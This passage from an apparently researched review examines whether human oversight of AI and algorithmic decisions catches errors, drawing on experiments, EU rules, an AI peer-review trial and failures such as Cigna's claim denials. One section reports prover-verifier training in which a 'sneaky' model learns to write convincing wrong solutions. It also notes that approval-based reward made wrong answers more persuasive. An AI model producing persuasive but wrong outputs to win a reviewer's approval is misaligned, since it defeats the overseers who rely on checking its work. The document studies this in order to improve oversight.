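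A direct test would not be hard to run with a set of reports that includes planted errors. Researchers could count which reports people accept with and without a "verified" label. They could also record how often people open a source, because the label might do harm mainly by making people stop looking for errors sooner. The results from Reis and colleagues make a large rise in acceptance seem less likely, at least for medical advice, but people who distrust AI doctors might still check a routine business report less carefully when it is labeled "verified".

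### Whether human involvement makes a decision acceptable

People who receive a decision may want to know whether it was legitimate as well as accurate, and laws that require human oversight partly serve that wish. If oversight legitimises decisions, people should rate the same decision more favourably when told that a human supervised it.

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, tested this with short invented scenarios in which a company's computer program chose adverts or songs, removed videos, selected job applicants or decided insurance claims. Participants rated how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate, on a slider from −100 to +100. In four of the surveys, with nearly 2,000 people in total, each scenario included a safeguard. The company notified people that a program had made the decision, assessed the system's impact, commissioned an outside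 audit, hired a professional to oversee the decision, or allowed an appeal to a review board.

Hiring a professional to oversee the decision did not make it seem more legitimate than just notifying people did. In one survey, the legitimacy rating was 6.5 points lower with the professional, and the other three showed no clear difference. Learning that the program had used someone's race lowered ratings by about 40 to 47 points. People evidently cared far more about how the program reached its decision than about whether a professional oversaw it.

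The right to appeal did help in two of the four surveys, by 4.5 and 8.3 points compared with notice. It mattered most after a bad outcome, such as a rejected insurance claim. Bad outcomes got an average rating of −4 in a survey that mentioned no safeguard and 18 in one that mentioned an appeal, while good outcomes got 33 and 36. The comparison is rough because different people answered the two surveys. An appeal lets the person challenge the decision, whereas an overseer may never look at her case.

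*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), is more favourable to human review. Its vignettes covered police searches, school admissions and refugee placement, and specified what the human did. The 1,598 participants, all in the United States, rated the fairness of each procedure from 1 to 7.

| Who analyses the case | Mean fairness rating |
|---|---|
| A computer, and a human analyses every case too | 5.20 |
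| A human alone | 4.89 |
| A computer, and a human analyses some cases | 4.84 |
| A computer alone, and no human can overrule it | 4.64 |

People rated the procedure with full human checking as the fairest, by a statistically significant margin. They also thought it was more accurate. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for that belief, its fairness advantage over a human working alone shrank by more than half. The vignettes gave no outcomes or error rates, so people inferred accuracy from the description of the procedure.

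Participants rated occasional checking about the same as a decision made entirely by a human, although in the vignette the official would usually rely on the computer alone. An organisation could therefore let a program settle most cases and still seem about as fair as one in which officials decide every case. This is a sign of legitimation, but a modest one, because occasional checking scored only 0.2 points higher than a procedure with no human control, and even that procedure scored above the middle of the scale.

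The two sets of vignettes differ in ways that may explain their results. "Hired a professional to oversee" could describe someone who never checks individual outputs, while Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's highest-rated official analyses every case in depth. People may also expect human involvement in police searches but not in choosing songs. Fairness and legitimacy are related but separate judgements, so the ratings aren't directly comparable. The more worrying possibility for accuracy is that readers give credit for a detailed account of a review even when the actual review was less thorough. Neither study tested this.

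### What users report and what they do

Patients sometimes act as if an AI and a doctor were reviewing each other. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 people in China who had asked an AI about their symptoms. Many took agreement between the AI and the doctor as confirmation. One patient with persistent stomach pain suspected a virus that was in the news, but the AI and the doctor both pointed to recent eating habits. The patient then accepted the diagnosis more readily and reported greater trust in the doctor.

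Such agreement can be good evidence if the doctor reached the conclusion separately, but patients can bring the AI's opinion to the consultation. An AI suggested to one participant with gum disease that irrigation might be an alternative to extracting a tooth. The dentist first recommended extraction, then agreed to irrigation when the patient asked about it. The treatment may well have been sensible, but the dentist's agreement was not an independent check on the AI's suggestion. Many participants also didn't tell their doctors they had used AI, so a doctor could easily mistake an AI's idea for the patient's own account.

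Disagreement could also shift trust. An AI told one participant that their radiating pain might be shingles, while a physician saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. Another physician later confirmed that shingles could cause such pain, and the participant lost trust in the first physician. The examination may still have been a reasonable precaution. Patients who know only which opinions matched can lose trust in a careful doctor.

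Ding and Wang then surveyed 546 people who had used AI for health questions and had also seen a health professional. Those who reported more agreement between the AI and the professional also reported more trust in physicians (correlation of 0.44). This doesn't show that agreement caused the trust. A person who is generally satisfied with her care may rate both highly, and the AI consultation and the medical visit didn't have to concern the same illness. The survey also didn't measure whether anyone's diagnosis was correct.

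People who use a tool with built-in review stages may still be willing to skip checking its output. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people, mostly software-engineering students and researchers, tried an AI system for writing literature reviews. The system stops for a person to approve the search strategy, select the papers and validate the final report. After about 15 minutes of use, 22 participants rated their trust in its summaries without further human checking at 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 were neutral, and 19 gave a 1 or 2. The ratings from people who described themselves as researchers did not differ detectably from the others.

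Participants who expected the tool to save them more time trusted it somewhat more (correlation 0.30). None of the participants had completed a full literature review with it, so Islam and colleagues suspect that the answers about trust and time savings partly reflect a general attitude towards AI. In written comments, some participants asked for clearer manual checkpoints and better links between the report and the papers behind it. There was no version of the tool without checkpoints, so the survey can't show whether the checkpoints raised trust.

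People's stated trust also may not predict what they do. In the second study by Reis and colleagues, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the medical advice. About 19% did so when they believed a physician had written the advice, 19% when they believed an AI had, and 23% when the label named both. These differences could be due to chance, so although participants rated AI advice lower, they did not show clearly less interest in the tool. However, saving a link does not show that someone would follow the medical advice.

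In Tokyo, people who did the income task with three AIs rated the pressure they felt from the AIs at only 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, but they switched their answers 84% of the time when all three disagreed with them. They may have been persuaded without feeling pressured. If so, asking readers whether a review influenced them would miss most of its effect.

Islam and colleagues treat the 22 high ratings as a willingness to let unverified text stand. But a questionnaire rating has no consequences for the person who gives it, and a researcher who has to put her name to a literature review may check it. The 19 people with low ratings might also approve text at a checkpoint without reading the sources when a deadline is close. To find out who would skip the check, a study would have to record whether people opened the papers before they approved the report.

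## Records and cases from organisations

Logs of which sources reviewers opened, how long they spent and how often they overruled the AI would show how review works in practice, but organisations have little reason to publish them. Most workplace evidence therefore comes from the rules organisations follow, investigations of failures and a few large trials.

### Green's survey of oversight rules

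Green sorted his 41 policy documents by their approach to human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law (GDPR) does. Fourteen stress that a person must keep discretion over the final decision. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, as a Washington State law on facial recognition does.

A rule against solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy, because almost any human involvement exempts a decision. It also changes little where the stakes are highest, since judges and child welfare workers already make the final decisions. Some laws with such a rule let people ask for human review afterwards, but this helps only people who know about the right and have the means to use it.

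Giving a person the final decision helps only if people overrule the algorithm in the right cases, and Green cites a series of studies in which they mostly did not. Judges in several parts of the United States often detained defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing before trial. Judges also made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

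None of the documents that call for meaningful oversight defines it precisely. They generally call for an overseer who has the authority to disagree, understands the system and weighs all the relevant information. Judges already have the authority to disagree. Explanations are supposed to help overseers understand the system, but they can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Green cites experiments in which people gave extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasised, apparently without noticing.

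Green builds on these failures to argue that if overseers can't correct a flawed algorithm, requiring them legitimises it by making it look safe without making it safer. His main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court knew of concerns about errors and bias in such tools. It still allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and ordered that a list of the concerns accompany each score. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

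Green sees a contradiction here, because the scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use them if they must not change any. The contradiction is weaker than he suggests, since a score can change some sentences without having changed the one in this case. His objection to the safeguard is more convincing. The court left individual judges to deal with the tool's errors, but a judge who sees one defendant at a time has no good way to learn how often the tool is wrong.

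Green adds that better oversight would not settle whether an agency should use a system at all. If overseers caught every error made by a police facial recognition system, critics who think the police shouldn't use such systems would find it harder to win the argument, because the agency could point to its excellent quality control.

### Approval before an algorithm is used

Green proposes to move the main decision from the frontline worker to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to publish a written justification and get it approved. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would have to show how far the decision depends on individual judgement and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests. An accurate algorithm could largely take over decisions that follow fixed rules, but an unreliable one should have no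 part in decisions that need a lot of discretion.

If the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it would also need evidence that they can. Green suggests testing human oversight first on laypeople, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then on practitioners. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, for example by tracking their overrides and checking those overrides for racial disparities.

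The public or an elected body would then decide whether to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology. City departments must report on a technology's proposed uses and effects, discuss the report at a public meeting and get the city council's approval.

### Replies to Green

Human oversight sometimes works better than Green's summary suggests. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz and colleagues, describes the research as mixed and tries to identify when oversight is effective. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists working with AI found a larger share of cancers than those working without it. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

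Much of the evidence against overrides compares a person using an algorithm with the algorithm alone. A government choosing whether to adopt an algorithm also needs to know how well its officials decided before they had it. An official who overrides good advice too often may still decide better with the advice than she did without it, and Green accepts that algorithmic advice can improve people's predictions. Mistaken overrides are also hard to identify. When a judge detains someone the tool would have released, for example, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released.

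The evidence that human oversight makes decisions seem legitimate is weaker than the evidence that overseers make mistakes. In Martin and Waldman's surveys, hiring a professional to oversee a decision did not make it seem more legitimate to the public. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that occasional human checks increased perceived fairness only slightly. Courts and legislators may be easier to reassure than the public, and Green quotes several who treat human oversight as a reason to permit an algorithm. His sample can't show how common this is, since ten of the 41 documents concern risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare that he included because they were controversial.

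Green's remedy is another review stage, so it could fail in the same ways. A city council may understand a long technical report no better than a caseworker understands a risk score, and the council's approval would carry more weight. Requiring evidence partly addresses this, since the council can ask how many planted errors the overseers caught. But the agency seeking approval would supply that figure, and catch rates in a trial can differ from those in everyday work.

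Where an algorithm is accurate but the decision needs discretion, Green would leave the decision to people unless research shows that the algorithm helps them. He also cites evidence that algorithms can make policy-relevant predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants. Where they do, waiting for that research means accepting more human errors. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how bad the algorithm's errors would be and how easily the people affected could reverse them.

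### The European rules

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, shares much of Green's scepticism but puts more effort into repairing oversight. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions, so a formal sign-off doesn't qualify. It also rejects the idea that a decision is no longer automated once a person supervises it. The EDPS says organisations should treat a system as if it made the decisions alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

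The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have a way to intervene, the information to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. In 2020, the external advisory group to Britain's exam regulator, Ofqual, lacked the power to intervene. It could not change how Ofqual applied an algorithm to standardise school exam grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

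The fourth condition is easy to overlook because a competent, attentive overseer may still not want what the people affected need. The EDPS describes a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. More time or better explanations might not have changed that.

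The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 names.

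For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because pairs in Skitka's experiment who watched the same screen together missed about as many events as people working alone. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

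Article 14 contains no minimum catch rate and no test of whether overseers notice errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't deal adequately with the design and working context that cause automation bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it can't control whether a hospital or a bank gives its staff time to heed it. On-screen reminders to verify also made no difference in Skitka's simulator.

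None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

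The delay came partly from missing technical standards, which are supposed to turn phrases like "effectively overseen" into something a company can check. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Even when all the rules are in force, a report on a refrigeration supplier will probably fall outside the high-risk categories, so the company that commissioned it will have to set its own standard for review.

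### An AI reviewer for 22,977 papers

The AAAI conference has published unusually detailed data on its trial of AI-written reviews. It received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Each paper also received at least two human reviews. The AI reviews were clearly labelled and contained no score or recommendation to accept or reject.

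OpenAI's GPT-5, now more than a year old, examined each paper in five stages, covering its story (what problem it claims to solve and whether the evidence supports that claim), presentation, experiments, technical correctness and significance. The model could run code and search for earlier research. It then drafted a review, checked it against the paper and revised it. The whole job took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

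To measure what share of errors the system caught, Biswas and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.4, plant 783 errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the full system with GPT-5 given a single instruction to review the paper.

| Kind of planted error | Errors | Caught with a single instruction | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
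| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Technical correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

Breaking the review into stages clearly helped, but the full system still caught only 64% of the planted errors. Two people examined 35 of the errors. They agreed that 22 were serious enough for a reviewer to raise and that nine were too minor to mention, and they disagreed about the other four. A sensible reviewer might well have left out the minor ones, so the catch rate for errors that matter could be higher than 64%.

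Without a false rejection rate alongside the catch rate, the test can't show how well the system distinguishes sound work from flawed work. The participants' complaints about nitpicking suggest that false alarms were a real problem.

The system also found some errors that its final review left out. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of the planted significance errors, but the final review mentioned only 45%. Some criticisms were dropped or blurred during drafting and revision, and an editor who read only the final review could not know that an earlier stage had raised them.

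A second model then checked the finished reviews for offensive language, bias, missing parts and similar problems. The organisers did not give this model the papers, so it could judge a review's presentation but not its accuracy. People inspected the reviews it flagged. Biswas and colleagues separately checked the 1,356 citations in a sample of 100 reviews. They found no invented papers and one citation that named the wrong venue.

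### What the conference participants thought

Authors, reviewers and senior committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one AI or human review. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.48 points higher for thoroughness. They also rated AI reviews as more prone to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to make technical errors (by 0.22 points). Similarly, CriticGPT found more real bugs than people did but also reported more bugs that didn't exist.

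Among the reviewers and committee members who rated an AI review, 47% thought it raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% thought it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. If both opinions are right, the AI and human reviewers often missed different things, which is when a second reviewer is most valuable.

The preference for AI reviews may be smaller than these averages suggest. Participation was voluntary, and authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. Authors also had more at stake, since some had just learned that the conference had rejected their paper. If they judged all reviews more harshly than other participants did, that alone would lower the average for human reviews more than the average for AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues compared the ratings within each group and found larger differences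 among authors than among reviewers and committee members.

The survey measured how people regarded the reviews and doesn't show whether the conference accepted better papers because of them. Every paper in full review received an AI review, so there was no comparison group without one. Only 14% of the reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 56% said it had not. The effect on decisions may have been modest, although people don't always notice what has influenced them.

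This may also change next time. Some participants worried that authors would start tailoring their papers to the AI reviewer, and experiments with rewritten papers show that this can raise scores. The organisers have kept their exact instructions to the model secret to make this kind of tailoring harder.

### Approval rates and time per case

Some regulators treat a very high approval rate as suspicious. Green cites guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office and an EU working party on data protection. Both warn that if people agree with a system too often, their decisions may count as solely automated.

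Even a careful reviewer will approve nearly everything if the system is good. Suppose an AI is right in 98% of cases, and a reviewer catches 80% of its errors and wrongly rejects 2% of its correct outputs. She approves 96.4% of cases. A colleague who reads nothing and rejects 36 cases in every 1,000 at random has the same approval rate, but about 2% of his approvals are wrong, compared with 0.4% of hers. A regulator that set a minimum number of overrides would be satisfied with both, and might encourage more people to reject cases at random.

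From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending, and officers made the final decision. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed the tool's recommendation. But they would also have done so if they had considered each case carefully and found the tool usually right, so frequent agreement alone doesn't establish automation bias.

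An approval rate is much more informative if we also know how often the system is right. London police tested a live facial recognition system that compared passers-by with a list of wanted people. According to research that Green cites, officers judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. If both rates refer to the same matches, at least two-thirds of the matches that officers accepted were wrong.

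A very short time spent on a case can show that the reviewer didn't read it properly, but a long time doesn't prove that they did. Average times need some caution because different ways of reviewing can produce the same figure. A reviewer who spends two minutes on one case in a hundred and approves the other 99 in a single click averages 1.2 seconds per case, the same as one who glances at each case for 1.2 seconds.

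### Claims denied in batches at Cigna

ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in March 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022 through an automated process called PxDx. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, or about 100 hours in total.

In many US states, a company doctor must review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect these doctors to examine patient records and use their expertise. The doctor's signature therefore presents the denial as a medical judgement about that patient, but according to ProPublica, the process skipped the steps that would justify that judgement.

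Two Cigna members filed a class action in California in July 2023. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports their allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a single month. If she had spent 160 hours that month on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. The plaintiffs also allege that Cigna misled customers into believing it would assess their claims individually.

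These are claims by journalists and plaintiffs, and Cigna disputes them. The Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* covers the company's response to the article and the lawsuit. A Cigna spokesperson told ProPublica that the company wanted to correct "many mischaracterizations" of the process.

Speed alone doesn't show that the denials were wrong. If a policy plainly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a program can apply that rule correctly without a doctor opening the file. According to the lawsuit, about 80% of appealed denials were overturned, but people with good cases are more likely to appeal, so that rate may not hold for all denials. Suppose only 5% of customers appealed and 80% of them won. Then 4% of all denials were overturned, 1% were upheld, and nobody knows whether the other 95% were correct. The share of wrong denials could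 be anything from 4% to 99%.

The 80% figure may not describe these claims. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of the US House of Representatives, cited a similar figure in a letter to Cigna. She wrote that patients might be paying for care their insurance should cover "if these figures are at all illustrative" of the company's commercial plans. Her wording suggests the figure came from another part of Cigna's business.

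The evidence that the review was cursory is therefore stronger than the evidence that its decisions were often wrong. If the time records are accurate, the doctors can't have read most of the files. A customer who received a denial would still have had reason to think a doctor had considered her case.

### Reviewers whose managers wanted approvals

Cases like this one reach the news because something appears to have gone wrong. Reporters rarely investigate a review process that catches a few errors each week, so these cases can't show how often review fails. They are more useful for showing how a review can stop working while it officially continues.

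Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and generated debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were responsible for checking the notices before anyone had to pay. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), investigations found that many employees processed them without a proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

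The EDPS concludes that these employees had the power and knowledge to override the system but were working towards the wrong goal. Better explanations of the system's output would have done little for employees who had to meet a daily target. Because employees were formally responsible for checking, the notices also looked more reliable than they were. A welfare recipient who got one could reasonably assume that an official had confirmed the debt.

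From 2014 to 2019, public employment offices in Poland used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the classification, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

An office that forbade changes would have recorded complete agreement between its advisers and the algorithm, because the advisers had no real choice. That agreement would not show that the algorithm was excellent or that the advisers were lazy. Interpreting an override rate requires knowing what happens to people who override.

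### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Green describes this as the first known American case of its kind. After the mistake came to light, representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the police for not following the proper investigative process. The police chief also blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer.

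The chief's view has some merit. He had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An officer who knows that should treat a match as a lead and look for other evidence before arresting anyone. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly.

But when a system is wrong so often, the person checking it has to reject almost all of the wrong matches for most approved matches to be correct. Suppose an officer approves 95% of correct matches and only 20% of wrong ones, as the strict reviewer of supplier reports did. If 4 in every 100 matches are correct, he would approve about 4 correct ones and 19 wrong ones, so five out of six approved matches would be wrong. For even half of the approved matches to be correct, he would have to approve wrong matches at about one twenty-fourth the rate of correct ones.

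The officers didn't choose the system or decide how much to rely on it. Green argues that the police chief and the companies bear more of the responsibility, because they introduced a tool known to be less accurate on Black faces in a city with a large Black population. With a human check in place, the department could keep using the tool on the grounds that an officer would catch its mistakes, and could discipline an officer who missed one.

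## Trials of ways to make review catch errors

Disciplining the Detroit detective did not make the next wrong match easier to spot. An organisation that wants its reviewers to catch more errors can change how they reach a judgement, what material they have to check, or how much one verdict counts. There is a little evidence for some easy changes, such as showing reviewers source quotations without a verdict, picking a reviewer from another model family, or letting people see dissent, though seeing dissent also made people doubt good advice. Researchers have also tried more demanding changes, which usually take more time or reduce accuracy.

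### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that recommendations made people's decision threshold more lenient without improving their ability to tell correct from incorrect. One remedy is to have reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the recommendation. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and pushes a person to think.

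*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the ordinary conditions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing conditions, people had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the AI's suggestion.

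| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the success rate when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than they would have without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have lowered the success rate when the AI was right. The averages imply a success rate of about 67% on those questions, compared with 72% when the suggestion appeared at once. If these rates held elsewhere, forcing would raise accuracy only where the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. These estimates are rough because they rely on rounded figures, and the five-point drop could be due to chance.

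Answering first did not work significantly better than waiting or clicking, so the experiment supports interrupting people in general more than having them answer first. People who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its review screen by user satisfaction could easily pick one that catches fewer errors.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of judging a case before or after seeing the AI's assessment. They modelled their task on RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and then confirm or change it, without first recording their own judgement. According to figures the paper cites, officials disagreed with the tool only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the people it rated as high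 risk went on to reoffend.

In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and judged how likely each was to be guilty. A supposed AI system gave the wrong assessment of the last defendant. Across both experiments, wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when people saw them before judging than when they saw them afterwards. Part of this difference follows from the design, since advice can't influence a judgement already made. But it still shows the value of having officials record their own view before they see the machine's answer.

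The benefit is less clear among professionals. *Who Goes First?* (2022) describes an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays. When the AI flagged an abnormality, radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made a provisional diagnosis first. Making a provisional diagnosis added no measurable time, but it didn't raise accuracy (90%, compared with 91% without it), partly because the AI alone scored 94% and was usually worth following. Radiologists who diagnosed first revised only about 5% of the findings on which they and the AI had differed.

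Other forcing designs have done worse. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 214 people judged an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

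People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who got the what-if question, but not significantly fewer than the control group. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, even though the people who answered it accepted more faulty drafts than any other group, so a question that feels useful may not help people catch more errors.

AI reviewers also do better when they don't see earlier verdicts, which a developer can easily leave out. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested AI judges with random scores and labels presented as earlier evaluations. In one experiment, accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points, and about a tenth of the correct judgements switched to the wrong label. Hiding a real earlier score could deprive the second judge of useful information, but if that judge has seen the first one's score, their agreement is weaker evidence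 that the score is right.

### Separate verdicts and a tie-breaker

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose having a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues calculated how this would have performed on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. On average, it would have been 4.45 points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

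The procedure gained accuracy even though it let more of the AI's errors through.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person receives the AI's advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final decision sided with it | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final decision rejected its answer | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice were reluctant to change their minds, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so a procedure that agreed with it more often was more accurate overall. An organisation mainly worried about rare but disastrous AI errors might still prefer reviewers who are slow to change their minds.

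The tie-breaker also adds labor costs, since 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, would have needed one. When the first person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody checks the case again. Berger and colleagues reused decisions that people had made for other purposes, so a live trial is still needed to test whether employees work as carefully when they know that a colleague may decide the case.

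### A written reason for each decision

In one trial, requiring people to give written reasons for their decisions had fairly encouraging results. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) describes the trial, which took place in a university data-science course. Students drafted a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight improvements. Four were sound, and the other four had deliberate flaws: an invented or misapplied theory with fake references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty reading of possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal. About half of the 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and the rest also had to write down why.

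| | Click only | Click and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time of the other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

The catch rate rose from 35% to 59%, and the students rejected no more of the sound suggestions than before. Discriminability, calculated with the usual formulas, rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. Those figures are rough because they come from group averages, but they suggest that the students became better judges as well as stricter ones. Making them decide on each suggestion separately wasn't enough. In a third group, which could accept everything at once, 32% did so, about the same share as in the click-only group.

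For every kind of flaw, the most common reason students wrote for accepting the suggestion was a vague endorsement such as "worth adding". Only 14 students who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it was factually wrong. Another 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. A student who rejects suggestions on those grounds could just as easily reject a real and important objection.

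Tao and colleagues can't tell whether the improvement came from the writing itself, the extra time, or the hint that some suggestions deserved doubt. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a reviewer would normally see at work. If one in ten were flawed and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the requirement would cut the flawed share of accepted suggestions from about 8% to 5%, and reviewing would still take more than twice as long.

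At work, thin reasons could also do harm, because a file with a reason beside every decision looks like the record of a careful review, however little the reasons explain. Tao and colleagues suggest more specific prompts, such as ones about what evidence to seek before accepting. A reviewer would find it much harder to answer "Where did you confirm the certificate?" with "worth adding", but the trial didn't test such questions.

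### Outputs that are easier to check

Developers can also train the producer to write answers that a reviewer can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this with grade-school maths problems. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether each solution was correct. The prover earned rewards for solutions that the verifier found convincing, but these had to be correct when it played the helpful role and wrong when it played the sneaky role. The verifier then trained on the new solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeated.

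As training progressed, people working under time pressure became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small model had taken part in the training. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. By contrast, when a model had trained heavily for correctness alone, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging its solutions as they did judging less optimised ones.

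Training for checkable solutions produced only about half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. A developer might avoid this loss by letting one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check. The developer would need to monitor the rewriting model, though, because it could obscure the step that contains the mistake.

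The training also needs an answer key to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. This is the main difference from the experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which the reward depended on approval and wrong answers became more persuasive. Clearer steps help a reviewer check a maths solution because the evidence is in the solution itself. However clearly the claim about the supplier's certificate is written, a reviewer can't check it without the certificate number and a link to the issuer's register.

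### Limits on what one verdict can do

Better reviewers are of limited help when nobody yet knows the right answer. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (October 2026), Wang, Spinde and colleagues argue that this is often the case in scientific review, because nobody can verify a paper's importance when a conference has to decide on it. They propose limiting the influence of each judgement until someone else has examined it.

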